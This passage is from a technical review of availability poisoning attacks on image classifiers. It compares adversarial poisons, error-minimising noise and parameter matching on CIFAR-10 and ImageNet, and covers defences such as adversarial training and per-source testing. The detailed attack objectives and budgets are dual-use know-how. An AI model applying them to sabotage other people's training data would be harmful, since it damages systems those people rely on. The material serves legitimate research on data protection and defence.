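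They offered two reasons. The first is that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, so the network cannot use it in place of the image's content. The second is that a network ignores only images with a low loss and learns more from images with a high loss. Adversarial noise raises the loss, so on this view it should make an image more useful to the victim.

Later results contradict the first reason. Yu and colleagues' linear classifier predicted the correct label from 91.5% of untargeted adversarial perturbations, so the noise can correlate strongly with the label even when the attacker does not plan it. The second reason is partly right. Victim models do learn a great deal from adversarial poisons, but they learn to connect real features with the wrong labels.

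That leaves the question of why the 20-step noise failed. The two attacks differed in several ways, and Fowl and colleagues varied some of them one at a time:

| Difference | Huang and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 20 | 250 | 16.53% with 50 steps; no result for 20 |
| Augmentation inside the attack | None described | Random flips and crops | 6.96% without it, 6.17% with it |
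| Restarts | None described | Eight | No ablation |
| Target | None | None, or one per class | 6.25% without a target, 7.25% with one |
| Length of victim training | 60 epochs | 100 epochs | No CIFAR-10 result; on ImageNet, 1.57% after 40 and 1.45% after 100 |

The number of steps is the best-supported explanation, but it may not be sufficient. If accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps between the one-step and 50-step attacks, a 20-step attack would leave the victim with about 30% accuracy, which could hardly count as robust. This estimate is rough because the one-step attack also takes a much larger step.

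Augmentation inside the attack changed accuracy by less than a point, at least with 250 steps. Class-targeting cannot explain the disagreement either, since the untargeted attack also brought accuracy below 10%. But untargeted attacks depend heavily on their random starting points, so Huang and colleagues may have had an unlucky start. Running the attack eight times and keeping the best result would reduce that risk, but this is conjecture, because neither paper varied the number of restarts.

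Each ablation also weakens only one part of an otherwise strong attack, so the ablations cannot show what happens when an attacker uses few steps, no augmentation and a single run together. The full attack, with all its restarts, needs a hundred times as many gradients per image as one run of 20 steps. Repeating the 20-step attack and then adding the other parts one by one would settle the question. Until someone does this, the 2021 result shows that one weak adversarial attack failed, but it does not show that separate computation was the reason.

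### Later comparisons with error-minimising noise

Several groups have since tested adversarial poisons and error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 victims. Absolute accuracies vary between studies, but each row below compares the two attacks within one study:

| Study | Adversarial, computed separately | Error-minimising, optimised jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | 6.25% | 19.85% |
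| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | 7.96% | 24.56% |
| *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, 2026 | 11.21% | 24.17% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 19.11% | 24.82% |

The separate attack did 6 to 17 points more damage in all four comparisons. This is better evidence than the original comparison alone, because the later groups were promoting or studying other methods and had less reason to favour adversarial poisoning.

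*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* compared eight other attacks with adversarial poisoning, and only its own new method did more damage. Victim accuracy was 9.95% with the new method and 11.21% with adversarial poisoning. The new method makes the features of images in the same class more alike, so it coordinates the perturbations. But the gap is only 1.26 points, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

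Liu and colleagues also varied the victim's data augmentation while keeping the rest of its training the same:

| Attack | Computed | No augmentation | Random flips and crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.93% | 91.45% |
| Error-minimising noise | Jointly | 21.43% | 24.82% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | Jointly | 21.36% | 23.24% |
| NTGA | Jointly | 27.60% | 30.22% |
| Class-targeted adversarial | Separately | 35.90% | 19.11% |
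| Self-ensemble protection | Separately | 28.43% | 8.94% |
| Perturbation-induced linearisation | Separately | 14.70% | 12.87% |

Robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the ordinary model in Huang and colleagues' method with an adversarially trained one.

Class-targeted adversarial poisons did less damage than any of the three jointly optimised poisons when the victim model trained without data augmentation, but more than all three when it trained with flips and crops. They also did more damage than both kinds of error-minimising noise under each of seven further augmentations.

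One possible reason is that Fowl and colleagues' attack optimises each perturbation over random flips and crops, so it suits a victim trained with them. Their ablation cannot test this, because it removed augmentation from the attack but not from the victim's training. Huang and colleagues trained their victims with standard augmentations, so the disagreement between the 2021 papers must have another cause.

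Perturbation-induced linearisation also computes its perturbations separately, and it was the strongest attack in the table without augmentation. Separate computation therefore does not by itself explain the poor result without augmentation.

### Results with a larger budget

Yu and Sakuma provide the widest comparison across datasets, averaged over ten runs. Their method for partly poisoned data needs a budget of 25/255, about a tenth of the range of each pixel value, so they gave the attacks below the same budget. These are the results when the attacker poisons every training image:

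| Attack | Computed | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% | 62.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | Jointly | 6.4% | 19.2% | 6.9% | 26.7% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | Jointly | 11.9% | 21.8% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| DeepConfuse | Jointly | 23.5% | 14.8% | – | – |
| Class-targeted adversarial | Separately | 9.7% | 8.2% | 7.8% | 21.8% |
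| Synthetic separable noise | Without optimisation | 6.8% | 19.1% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Autoregressive noise | Without optimisation | 6.8% | 11.8% | 3.0% | – |

The class-targeted attack was the strongest only on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed street numbers, error-minimising noise did slightly more damage. That gap means little, because some digits are so much more common than others in SVHN that a network that always gives the same answer can score anywhere from about 6% to 20%, depending on the digit. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise did more damage than the class-targeted attack by less than a percentage point, and unoptimised noise did more damage than either.

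The ImageNet subset provides the best evidence for joint optimisation. Robust error-minimising noise reduced accuracy to 9.2%, compared with 21.8% for the class-targeted attack. But ordinary error-minimising noise, which is also jointly optimised, was weaker than both, so the advantage may come from using an adversarially trained model.

The class-targeted result is also surprisingly weak, given that Fowl and colleagues reached 1.45% on all of ImageNet with a third of the budget. Yu and Sakuma used a fifth of the images in 100 classes, and their default crafting model was a three-layer convolutional network. If they also used that network for this baseline, it may have been too small, and trained on too few images (about 260 per class), to be accurate enough to supply good features of the target classes.

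### Differences in goals and computation

The best victim accuracy depends on the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues distinguish papers that aim for the lowest possible accuracy, including Fowl and colleagues', from papers that aim for random guessing, including Huang and colleagues'. They prefer random guessing as a standard because a victim that makes systematic errors has still learned something from the protected images. An attack that only hides the content should leave a CIFAR-10 victim guessing at random, with about 10% accuracy, so it cannot match 6.25% even if it works perfectly. Error-minimising noise does worse than the strongest adversarial poisons by either standard, since its victims usually scored about 20–25%, which is both higher and further from 10%.

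Joint optimisation is not always slower than computing perturbations separately, even though DeepConfuse took days. Liu and colleagues needed about 40,100 seconds to generate class-targeted adversarial poisons for CIFAR-10, but only 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller difference. The number of restarts may explain why the adversarial attack took so much longer in the first study, but neither study gave both attacks equal computing time.

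Differences in budget and victim training make comparisons between papers unreliable. Huang and colleagues used 16/255 on their ImageNet subset, twice the budget of the adversarial poisons that Fowl and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Synthetic and autoregressive noise are normally limited in overall length instead of at each pixel, so the table of results from Liu and colleagues above leaves them out. Yu and Sakuma trained their victims with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, while the two 2021 papers used stochastic gradient descent.

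Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) warned in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the testing setup. Differences in setup still made it hard to compare new methods accurately, so Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) built *APBench*, a common benchmark for availability attacks and defences.

### Shared patterns and separate computation

Coordination may matter more at smaller perturbation budgets, but the comparisons above all use 8/255 or more. Once a separate attack has cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.25%, a joint attack can lower it by only another 6.25 points. At 4/255, the class-targeted attack leaves the victim model with 23.79% accuracy, so a joint attack would have more room to improve on it.

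An experiment could also add coordination to the strongest separate attack. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* came close to this by adding its mutual-information penalty to adversarial poisoning. The penalty improved the attack by only about a point, but the attack had little room to improve at this budget.

Independent perturbations are weaker when they are random noise, which has no shared pattern linked to the label and does almost no harm. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, such noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 94.45% to 94.11%. Perturbations computed separately against one trained network do share patterns linked to the label, and some of them are among the strongest poisons on record.

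## When only part of the training set is poisoned

A company that scrapes images from several websites will probably collect some unaltered ones. In the comparison at 25/255, a ResNet-18 trained only on class-targeted adversarial poisons had 8.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same architecture reached 87.2% when the poisons made up 80% of the training set.

A network trained on clean data scored 94.1% in that comparison, so the partly poisoned set seems to have lowered the victim's accuracy by about seven points. But the victim also had fewer usable images, which alone lowers accuracy.

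### The clean-subset baseline

Let $A_{\text{full}}$ be the accuracy after training on the whole dataset without any poison, $A_{\text{mix}}$ the accuracy after training on the partly poisoned set, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy after training on its clean part alone. Then

$$A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{mix}}=(A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{clean}})+(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{mix}})$$

The first bracket is the damage from having fewer clean images, which an attacker could also cause by deleting the other images instead of poisoning them. Only the second bracket measures the effect of the poisoned images. If it is zero, the victim would do equally well without them; if it is positive, they are harmful; and if it is negative, the victim has still learned something from them.

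Someone who wants to keep photographs out of a company's model only needs the poisoned images to be useless for training. Under Liu and colleagues' definition of unlearnability, a model trained on a dataset that is 30% clean should perform as though it had trained on the clean images alone. A saboteur has to push performance below that level, because the victim could have collected the clean images anyway.

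### Adversarial poisons mixed with clean images

Fowl and colleagues measured this baseline for their own attack, with a budget of 8/255:

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
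| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

In the first row, adding the poisoned images to the clean tenth of CIFAR-10 raised the victim's score by three points. The mixture still scored nine points below the 94.56% of a network trained on fully clean data, so comparing it only with that score can make the poison look harmful.

The 45,000 poisoned images did not help much for their number. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 clean images raised accuracy by 5.60 points, so on a straight-line estimate the poisoned images helped about as much as 2,700 clean ones would have. With 20% of the data clean, the poisoned images had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy. With half or more clean, they lowered accuracy on both datasets, by at most 1.59 points. Fowl and colleagues conclude that a victim would have done just as well by throwing the poisoned images away, which fits every row except the first.

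### Error-minimising noise and other poisons

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise and found that the mixture was better than its clean part at every share:

| Poisoned share | Clean part alone | Mixture, one perturbation per image | Mixture, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
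| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |

Class-wise noise, the stronger of the two when every image is poisoned, had no consistent advantage in mixtures.

Liu and colleagues tested eight attacks with up to 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Their small differences mean little, because the baseline itself was unstable. For a half-clean dataset, the clean part alone gave anything from 81.87% to 88.59% in different runs. With 90% poisoned, the pattern is clearer. The clean tenth alone gave between 68.78% and 71.12% in five runs, while the mixtures gave:

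| Attack | All images poisoned | 90% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94% | 82.47% |
| Perturbation-induced linearisation | 12.87% | 76.97% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.57% | 79.55% |
| Class-targeted adversarial | 19.11% | 80.40% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.24% | 74.86% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 23.92% | 74.30% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82% | 70.37% |
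| NTGA | 30.22% | 71.49% |

The attacks that did the most damage when the whole training set was poisoned tended to help the victim most when the poisons were mixed with clean data. The rank correlation between damage at 100% poisoning and accuracy at 90%, calculated from these figures, is 0.88. Adding adversarial poisons to the clean tenth of the data raised accuracy by about ten points over training on that tenth alone, while adding data with error-minimising noise barely helped.

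The wrong-class explanation accounts for part of this, since clean images can correct the labels that a model trained on adversarial poisons attaches to real features. In the last-layer experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, adversarial poisons left the most useful features, followed by autoregressive, synthetic and error-minimising noise, which is also their order in the right-hand column.

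The ten-point gain is larger than the three-point gain Fowl and colleagues found with the same share of clean data. Their models already reached 82.30% accuracy when trained on the clean tenth alone, so they had less room to improve.

### Poisoning a whole class

The share of the dataset that is poisoned matters less than how the attacker spreads the poison over the classes. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to every training image of a bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. This poisoned only 10% of the dataset, but the network misclassified most clean test images of birds. It still recognised the other classes and did not start labelling them as birds. Liu and colleagues found similar results with perturbation-induced linearisation.

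In such a dataset, no clean image links the features of a bird to the label "bird". The same applies to the 50 protected people in the face-recognition experiments. The network rarely recognised them, but it recognised everyone else 86% of the time. If a person protects only some of their photographs, the network will probably learn their face from the rest.

Protecting a whole class works less well against face verification, in which a system compares the feature vectors of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Huang and colleagues found that verification still worked well for the 50 protected people, though less well than for the others. From the clean photographs of thousands of other people, the network had learned to compute feature vectors that also work for faces it has not learned. Only poisoning everyone's photographs made verification fail, lowering the area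 under the curve (the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one) from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

### Why a few clean images are enough

The two-class model with one strong feature and 30,000 weak ones predicts much more damage from partial poisoning. Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features in 80% of the samples. Measured in the direction of the label, the average of each weak feature is then $0.2\times0.01-0.8\times0.01=-0.006$. A rule that compares the class means learns the weights $(1,-0.006,\dots,-0.006)$, and its accuracy on clean data is

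$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-30{,}000\times0.006\times0.01}{\sqrt{1+30{,}000\times0.006^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.8}{\sqrt{2.08}}\right)\approx 29\%$$

Training on only the clean fifth of the data, with enough samples, would give 97.7% accuracy. By this calculation the poison should be extremely harmful, but deep networks trained on similar mixtures lose almost no accuracy.

The rule does badly because it has one weight per feature and applies the same weights to clean and shifted samples. The best possible classifier for the mixed data is nonlinear and scores about 65% on clean data. Because the weak features agree with the label in one sample out of five, it caps their evidence at odds of four to one, so the strong feature can sometimes outweigh them.

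The rest of the gap closes if the classifier can tell shifted samples from clean ones. If every shifted sample also contained a faint mark that clean samples lack, a flexible classifier could learn one rule for marked samples and another for unmarked ones, and would again score 97.7% on clean data. Deep networks probably do something similar. A perturbation is a regular pattern that ordinary photographs do not contain in the same form, so a network can fit the shortcut where it appears and use the real features elsewhere.

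Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, provide related evidence from networks that had already learned useful features before seeing any poison. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and continued its training on CIFAR-10 images that all had error-minimising noise. It reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 84.10% when the images were clean. As they replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, accuracy fell towards that of a network trained from scratch. Clean images in a partly poisoned training set may similarly give the network real features that it then keeps using.

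### Parameter matching

Zhe and Sakuma (2024) designed an attack for mixed datasets in *Parameter Matching Attack*. (The 2025 version is titled *Beyond Full Poisoning*, and some citations give the first author's surname as Yu.) They report that simply adding clean images to the simulated training in earlier methods did not work. They hypothesize that the usual objective conflicts with itself, because the victim lowers its loss on clean training images while the attacker wants a high loss on new images from the same distribution, and a network that has learned the clean training images well will usually do well on the new ones.

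Their solution is to aim for a particular bad network, called the destination model, instead of maximising the loss. They train it on unperturbed versions of the images the attacker will perturb, with random wrong labels, and on other clean images with correct labels. It therefore fits clean images like those the victim will have, but the wrong labels spoil its accuracy on new images. This should reduce the conflict, since the victim can learn its clean images and still move towards the destination model.

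Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of images to perturb and a batch of other clean images.
2. Train a stand-in for the victim for one step on both batches, with the current perturbations and correct labels. Call its new weights $\theta_{t+1}$.
3. Train the destination model for one step on the same images, without perturbations and with wrong labels for the first batch. Its weights change from $\theta^{\text{des}}_t$ to $\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}$.
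4. Change the perturbations in small gradient-sign steps, clipped to the budget, to reduce the distance

$$d=\frac{\lVert\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator keeps the distance on a useful scale late in training, when the weights change very little.

The perturbation of image $i$ affects $d$ only through the stand-in's latest training step. Apart from a positive factor, the gradient with respect to it is

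$$M_i^{\top}\big(\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\big)$$

where $M_i$ is the matrix from the influence formula, evaluated at the perturbed image and the stand-in's current weights. The bracket is the same for every image in the batch and depends on all their perturbations, so each image moves to close whatever gap the others have left. The perturbations are therefore jointly optimised, although the method looks only one training step ahead, like DeepConfuse.

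The attacker does not need the victim's clean images. In the main experiments, the attacker used a separate sample from the same distribution, as large as the set to be perturbed. Knowing the victim's images helped only slightly, lowering accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% with 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

The stand-in was a three-layer convolutional network, while most victims were ResNet-18s. These networks have different sets of weights, so the attack cannot work by moving the victim's weights to the destination. More likely, the perturbed images with correct labels teach a network roughly what the original images with wrong labels would. The effect also carried over to other architectures. With 80% of the training set poisoned, a VGG16 scored 54.8% and a DenseNet-121 55.5%.

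### Results at different budgets

The attack needs large perturbations. This table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Budget | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

At the usual budget, the attack is no better than the others. At three times that budget, it is far ahead of them. Zhe and Sakuma compared it with earlier attacks at 25/255:

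| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 40% poisoned | 80% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial | 91.9% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| DeepConfuse | 92.9% | 86.4% | 14.8% |
| Error-minimising noise | 91.9% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 93.5% | 93.8% | 21.8% |
| Parameter matching | 72.0% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

The lead was similar on other datasets. With 80% of the training set poisoned, the victim reached 36.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.7% under adversarial poisoning, and 37.3% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 57.5%.

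Zhe and Sakuma compare these scores with a single clean score for each dataset, apparently from training on all of it, rather than with a score from training on the clean part alone. Other groups' scores with 20% of CIFAR-10, which range from about 79% to 88%, are a rough substitute. The victims here may have had less clean data than that, because the attacker's own sample came from the same 50,000 images. If the researchers divided all of them as described, the victim had about 5,600 clean images in the 80% case. Published scores for 5,000 clean images range from about 69% to 82%. The 60.2% score is below all of these baselines and the 90.9% score at 8/255 is above them, so only the first indicates harm.

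### What the attack shows about joint optimisation

This is the clearest case in which a jointly optimised attack beats separately computed perturbations. But joint optimisation alone was not enough, since DeepConfuse and both kinds of error-minimising noise are also jointly optimised and failed on mixed data almost as completely as adversarial poisoning did. Parameter matching also includes clean images in its simulated training and targets a network that the victim can reach while fitting those images.

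An experimenter could test how much coordination contributes by keeping the same destination model but computing each perturbation without the others. For example, the stand-in could train only on unperturbed images, and each perturbation could then be chosen on its own to reduce the remaining distance to the destination model. If this version did nearly as much damage, the choice of destination model would explain the result. Parameter matching loses its advantage when every training image is poisoned, since adversarial poisoning then left the victim with less than half the accuracy that parameter matching did.

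The attack must poison at least 40% of the training data to be effective, even with perturbations as large as 25/255. Zhe and Sakuma argue that this is not excessive, because a company would need one and a half times as much clean data as poisoned data to bring the share below 40%. This argument is reasonable if one large platform perturbs all its images, but it does not apply to a small website or a single user, whose images may be a tiny part of what the company collects.

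### Finding the poisoned source

Zhe and Sakuma also describe a simple way to defeat their attack. A company that collects images from several sources trains a separate network on each source and tests each network on clean images. A network trained only on poisoned images scores around 20% on CIFAR-10, while one trained on clean images does much better. The company then discards the source with the low score. In their experiments, this test found the poisoned source every time.

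The test requires no knowledge of the perturbations, and it should work even better against adversarial poisons, which lower accuracy further when used alone. But it requires a trusted set of clean test images, and the company must know where each image came from. Each source must also be mostly clean or mostly poisoned. If individual users perturb their own photographs on every website, all the sources are mixed and may look alike.

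Training one network per source adds computation, but if the sources divide up a fixed dataset, one pass over every source takes about as much as one pass over the whole dataset. After discarding the poisoned source, the company is back at the clean-subset baseline. This defeats sabotage, but it still satisfies an owner who only wanted to keep the images out of the model, as Zhe and Sakuma point out.

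### Whether partial poisoning must fail

Liu and colleagues argue that unlearnable examples cannot lower accuracy much when part of the dataset is clean. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share, $L_u$ the average loss on the poisoned images and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean ones. After one gradient step with a small learning rate $\eta$, the clean loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\Big[\alpha\,\nabla L_u\cdot\nabla L_c+(1-\alpha)\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2\Big]$$

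They assume that the two gradients are orthogonal throughout training. The first term then disappears, leaving

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta(1-\alpha)\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2$$

The victim model learns from the clean images as if the poisoned ones were absent, but more slowly. When 80% of the images are poisoned, it learns at a fifth of the speed, which longer training can make up for.

The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained networks on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 and measured the cosine between the gradients from clean and perturbed versions of the same images. For adversarial poisons, it was 0.62 before training, 1.00 after one epoch and 0.94 after three, and it settled near zero only around the ninth. In the early epochs, the poisoned images therefore pushed the network in almost the same direction as clean ones, which may be why they can help a little in mixtures.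 These networks were also trained without any clean images, so their weights could differ greatly from those of a network trained on a mixture.

Even where the assumption holds, the result is only about the loss on clean training images. A network can fit those images perfectly and still do badly on new ones, as the destination model is meant to.

Parameter matching does not contradict the theorem, because nothing forces an attacker to keep the gradients orthogonal. The general formula shows what would be needed for a step to raise the clean loss:

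$$-\frac{\nabla L_u\cdot\nabla L_c}{\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2}>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

When 80% of the training set is poisoned, the poisoned gradient must oppose the clean gradient and be at least a quarter as strong to cancel it. When 40% is poisoned, it must be at least one and a half times as strong. Images that imitate wrongly labelled ones could produce this opposition, but testing this directly would require measuring both gradients while a network trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images.

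The results at 25/255 contradict the broader claim that perturbing only part of the training set cannot substantially lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test parameter matching, and they limited most of their attacks to 8/255 or a comparable overall length. At 8/255 the claim still fits the measurements, including the 90.9% accuracy measured under parameter matching.

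## Training methods that undo the poison

An attacker cannot change the perturbations after releasing the data, but the victim can choose how to train on it. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained normally on class-targeted poisons had 7.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while one trained adversarially on the same poisons had 83.01%.

### A bound on the damage

Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that adversarial training limits the harm an attacker can do within a given budget. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean images and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the same distribution after the attacker has moved each image by at most $\epsilon$. The clean risk $R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})$ is a classifier's average loss on clean images. The adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})$ is the average of the highest loss that any change of up to $\epsilon$ can cause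 on a poisoned image. Theorem 1 states that, for every classifier $f$,

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\le R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

The proof is short. If the attacker moved an image by at most $\epsilon$, the clean original lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned copy. The original is therefore one of the images that the adversarial risk takes into account when it looks for the highest loss. For a clean image $x$ with poisoned copy $\hat x$ and label $y$,

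$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\le\max_{\|x'-\hat x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)$$

Averaging over all images gives the theorem. It requires the labels to be unchanged, but it holds however the attacker chose the perturbations, whether by computing them separately or by optimising them jointly.

The defender's budget must be at least as large as the attacker's, or the clean image may lie outside the region that adversarial training covers. The theorem still holds if the defender's budget is much larger, but the bound may be far above the real clean risk.

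The theorem does not promise that the adversarial risk will be low. A classifier that gets everything wrong satisfies it too. The same reasoning gives a limit from the other side, since any image within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned copy is within $2\epsilon$ of the clean one:

$$R_{\text{adv}}^{\epsilon}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\le R_{\text{adv}}^{2\epsilon}(f,\mathcal{D})$$

If a network withstood changes of 16/255 on clean images, adversarial training on poisons made with 8/255 would therefore be guaranteed to have a good solution. But the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues withstood changes of 8/255 on only 45.8% of test images, so the guarantee is too weak to explain an accuracy of 83%.

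The theorem also assumes that the defender knows the whole poisoned distribution and finds the exact maximum for each image. In practice, the defender has a limited training set and approximates the maximum with a few steps of PGD. Tao and colleagues used seven steps and note that the defence depends on how well the trained network generalises.

The defender also has to train against the right kind of change. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that have a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit is always 0 for cars and 1 for trucks, so a network can ignore the photograph. An ordinarily trained VGG-16 scored 99.9% on these images and 49.1% when the digits were random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel value, which raised the random-digit accuracy only to 51.6%. When Tao and colleagues instead allowed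 any change to the digit and none to the photograph, it rose to 91.2%.

### Results and costs

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for both attacker and defender, adversarial training raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on class-targeted adversarial poisons from 15.70% to 84.18%. The same training on clean images gave 85.18%. Tao and colleagues also tested five other attacks, including the jointly optimised DeepConfuse, and accuracy under adversarial training was between 82.84% and 86.74% for all six. DeepConfuse had the lowest accuracy, but it was only 1.34 points below that of the class-targeted poisons, which are computed separately.

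The perturbations used in training have to be worst-case. When Tao and colleagues used random noise of the same size instead, the network scored only 17.32% on the class-targeted poisons.

Fowl and colleagues compared adversarial training with six other defences, all against class-targeted poisons with a budget of 8/255:

| Defence | What it does during training | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
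| None | – | 7.25% |
| Adversarial training | Perturbs each batch to raise the loss | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | Limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Removes a patch of the image | 8.11% |
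| Random noise | Adds noise of up to 8/255 | 6.55% |

Cutout and CutMix probably fail because the perturbation covers the whole image, so the remaining pixels still contain plenty of it. Differentially private training reduces the influence of each training image, which should help less against a poison whose effect comes from thousands of images that share a pattern.

Adversarial training has substantial drawbacks. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data from 94.62% to 85.18%. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger loss on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91%, and they expect poisoned data to make this worse. Each training step also needs several extra gradient computations, so training with seven steps of PGD takes about eight times as much computation. Tao and colleagues warn that adversarial training can also widen differences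 in accuracy between groups.

Some variants of adversarial training lose less accuracy. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples, reached 87.43% accuracy on clean data and 86.05% on the class-targeted poisons.

### A smaller defence budget can be enough

The accuracy lost to the defence depends heavily on the defender's budget, and defending against adversarial poisons takes a much smaller budget than Theorem 1 requires. Tao and colleagues varied the budget against perturbations with an overall length of 0.5. The best defence budget was about 0.25 for perturbations computed separately for each image, and about 0.4 for optimised ones shared by a whole class. A budget of about 0.1 greatly reduced the effect of random class-wise noise.

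Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found an even larger difference. They made all their poisons for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and trained ResNet-18 victims with different defence budgets:

| Defence budget | Clean data | Class-targeted adversarial | Error-minimising | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 22.51% | 13.20% | 16.27% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 92.16% | 22.08% | 41.53% |
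| 2/255 | 92.37% | 90.53% | 71.43% | 85.13% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.02% | 88.62% | 88.96% |

A defence budget of 1/255 undid almost all the damage from the adversarial poisons. The victim scored only 2.5 points less than a network trained normally on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the same budget raised accuracy from 13.75% to 70.03%, compared with 76.27% for normal training on clean data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 9.10% to 75.14%, compared with 80.66% for normal training on clean data.

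The wrong-class explanation can account for this recovery. Adversarial poisons work through features that tiny changes can erase or reverse, and even mild adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on them. The network then relies more on the visible content, which still matches the label. In the two-class model used earlier, the best adversarially trained linear classifier gives the reversed weak features no weight. Theorem 1 cannot explain the recovery, because most clean images are much farther than 1/255 from their poisoned copies.

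Error-minimising noise withstood the smallest defence budget on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its simple, consistent patterns remain recognisable after a change of 1/255. However, Fu and colleagues' adversarial poisons were weak even against ordinary training. A model trained on them scored 22.51%, about three times the score Fowl and colleagues reported for class-targeted poisons. Stronger adversarial poisons might take a larger defence budget to undo.

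Adversarial training also helps when only part of the data is poisoned. Fu and colleagues used a defence budget of 2/255 on a training set in which 80% of the images were adversarial poisons. The model reached 91.48% accuracy, compared with 83.37% for the clean 20% alone and 92.37% for a fully clean dataset. The poisoned images had become almost as useful as clean ones, so the poison would fail even if the owner only wanted to stop the model from learning from them.

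### Noise made to withstand adversarial training

Fu and colleagues tried to restore the protection by including adversarial training in the attack. Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on a training image, but an adversarially trained victim perturbs the image again and raises the loss. Their robust version looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after this second perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho_u}\ \max_{\|\delta'_i\|\le\rho_a}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\delta'_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

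Here $\delta_i$ is the released noise, $\delta'_i$ is the change an adversarially trained victim might make, and $\rho_u$ and $\rho_a$ are their budgets. The attacker needs $\rho_u>\rho_a$. If $\rho_u\le\rho_a$, the victim's budget allows $\delta'_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. The maximum loss over $\delta'_i$ is therefore at least the loss on the clean image, so the noise cannot make the image easier to fit. This is the argument of Theorem 1 from the attacker's side.

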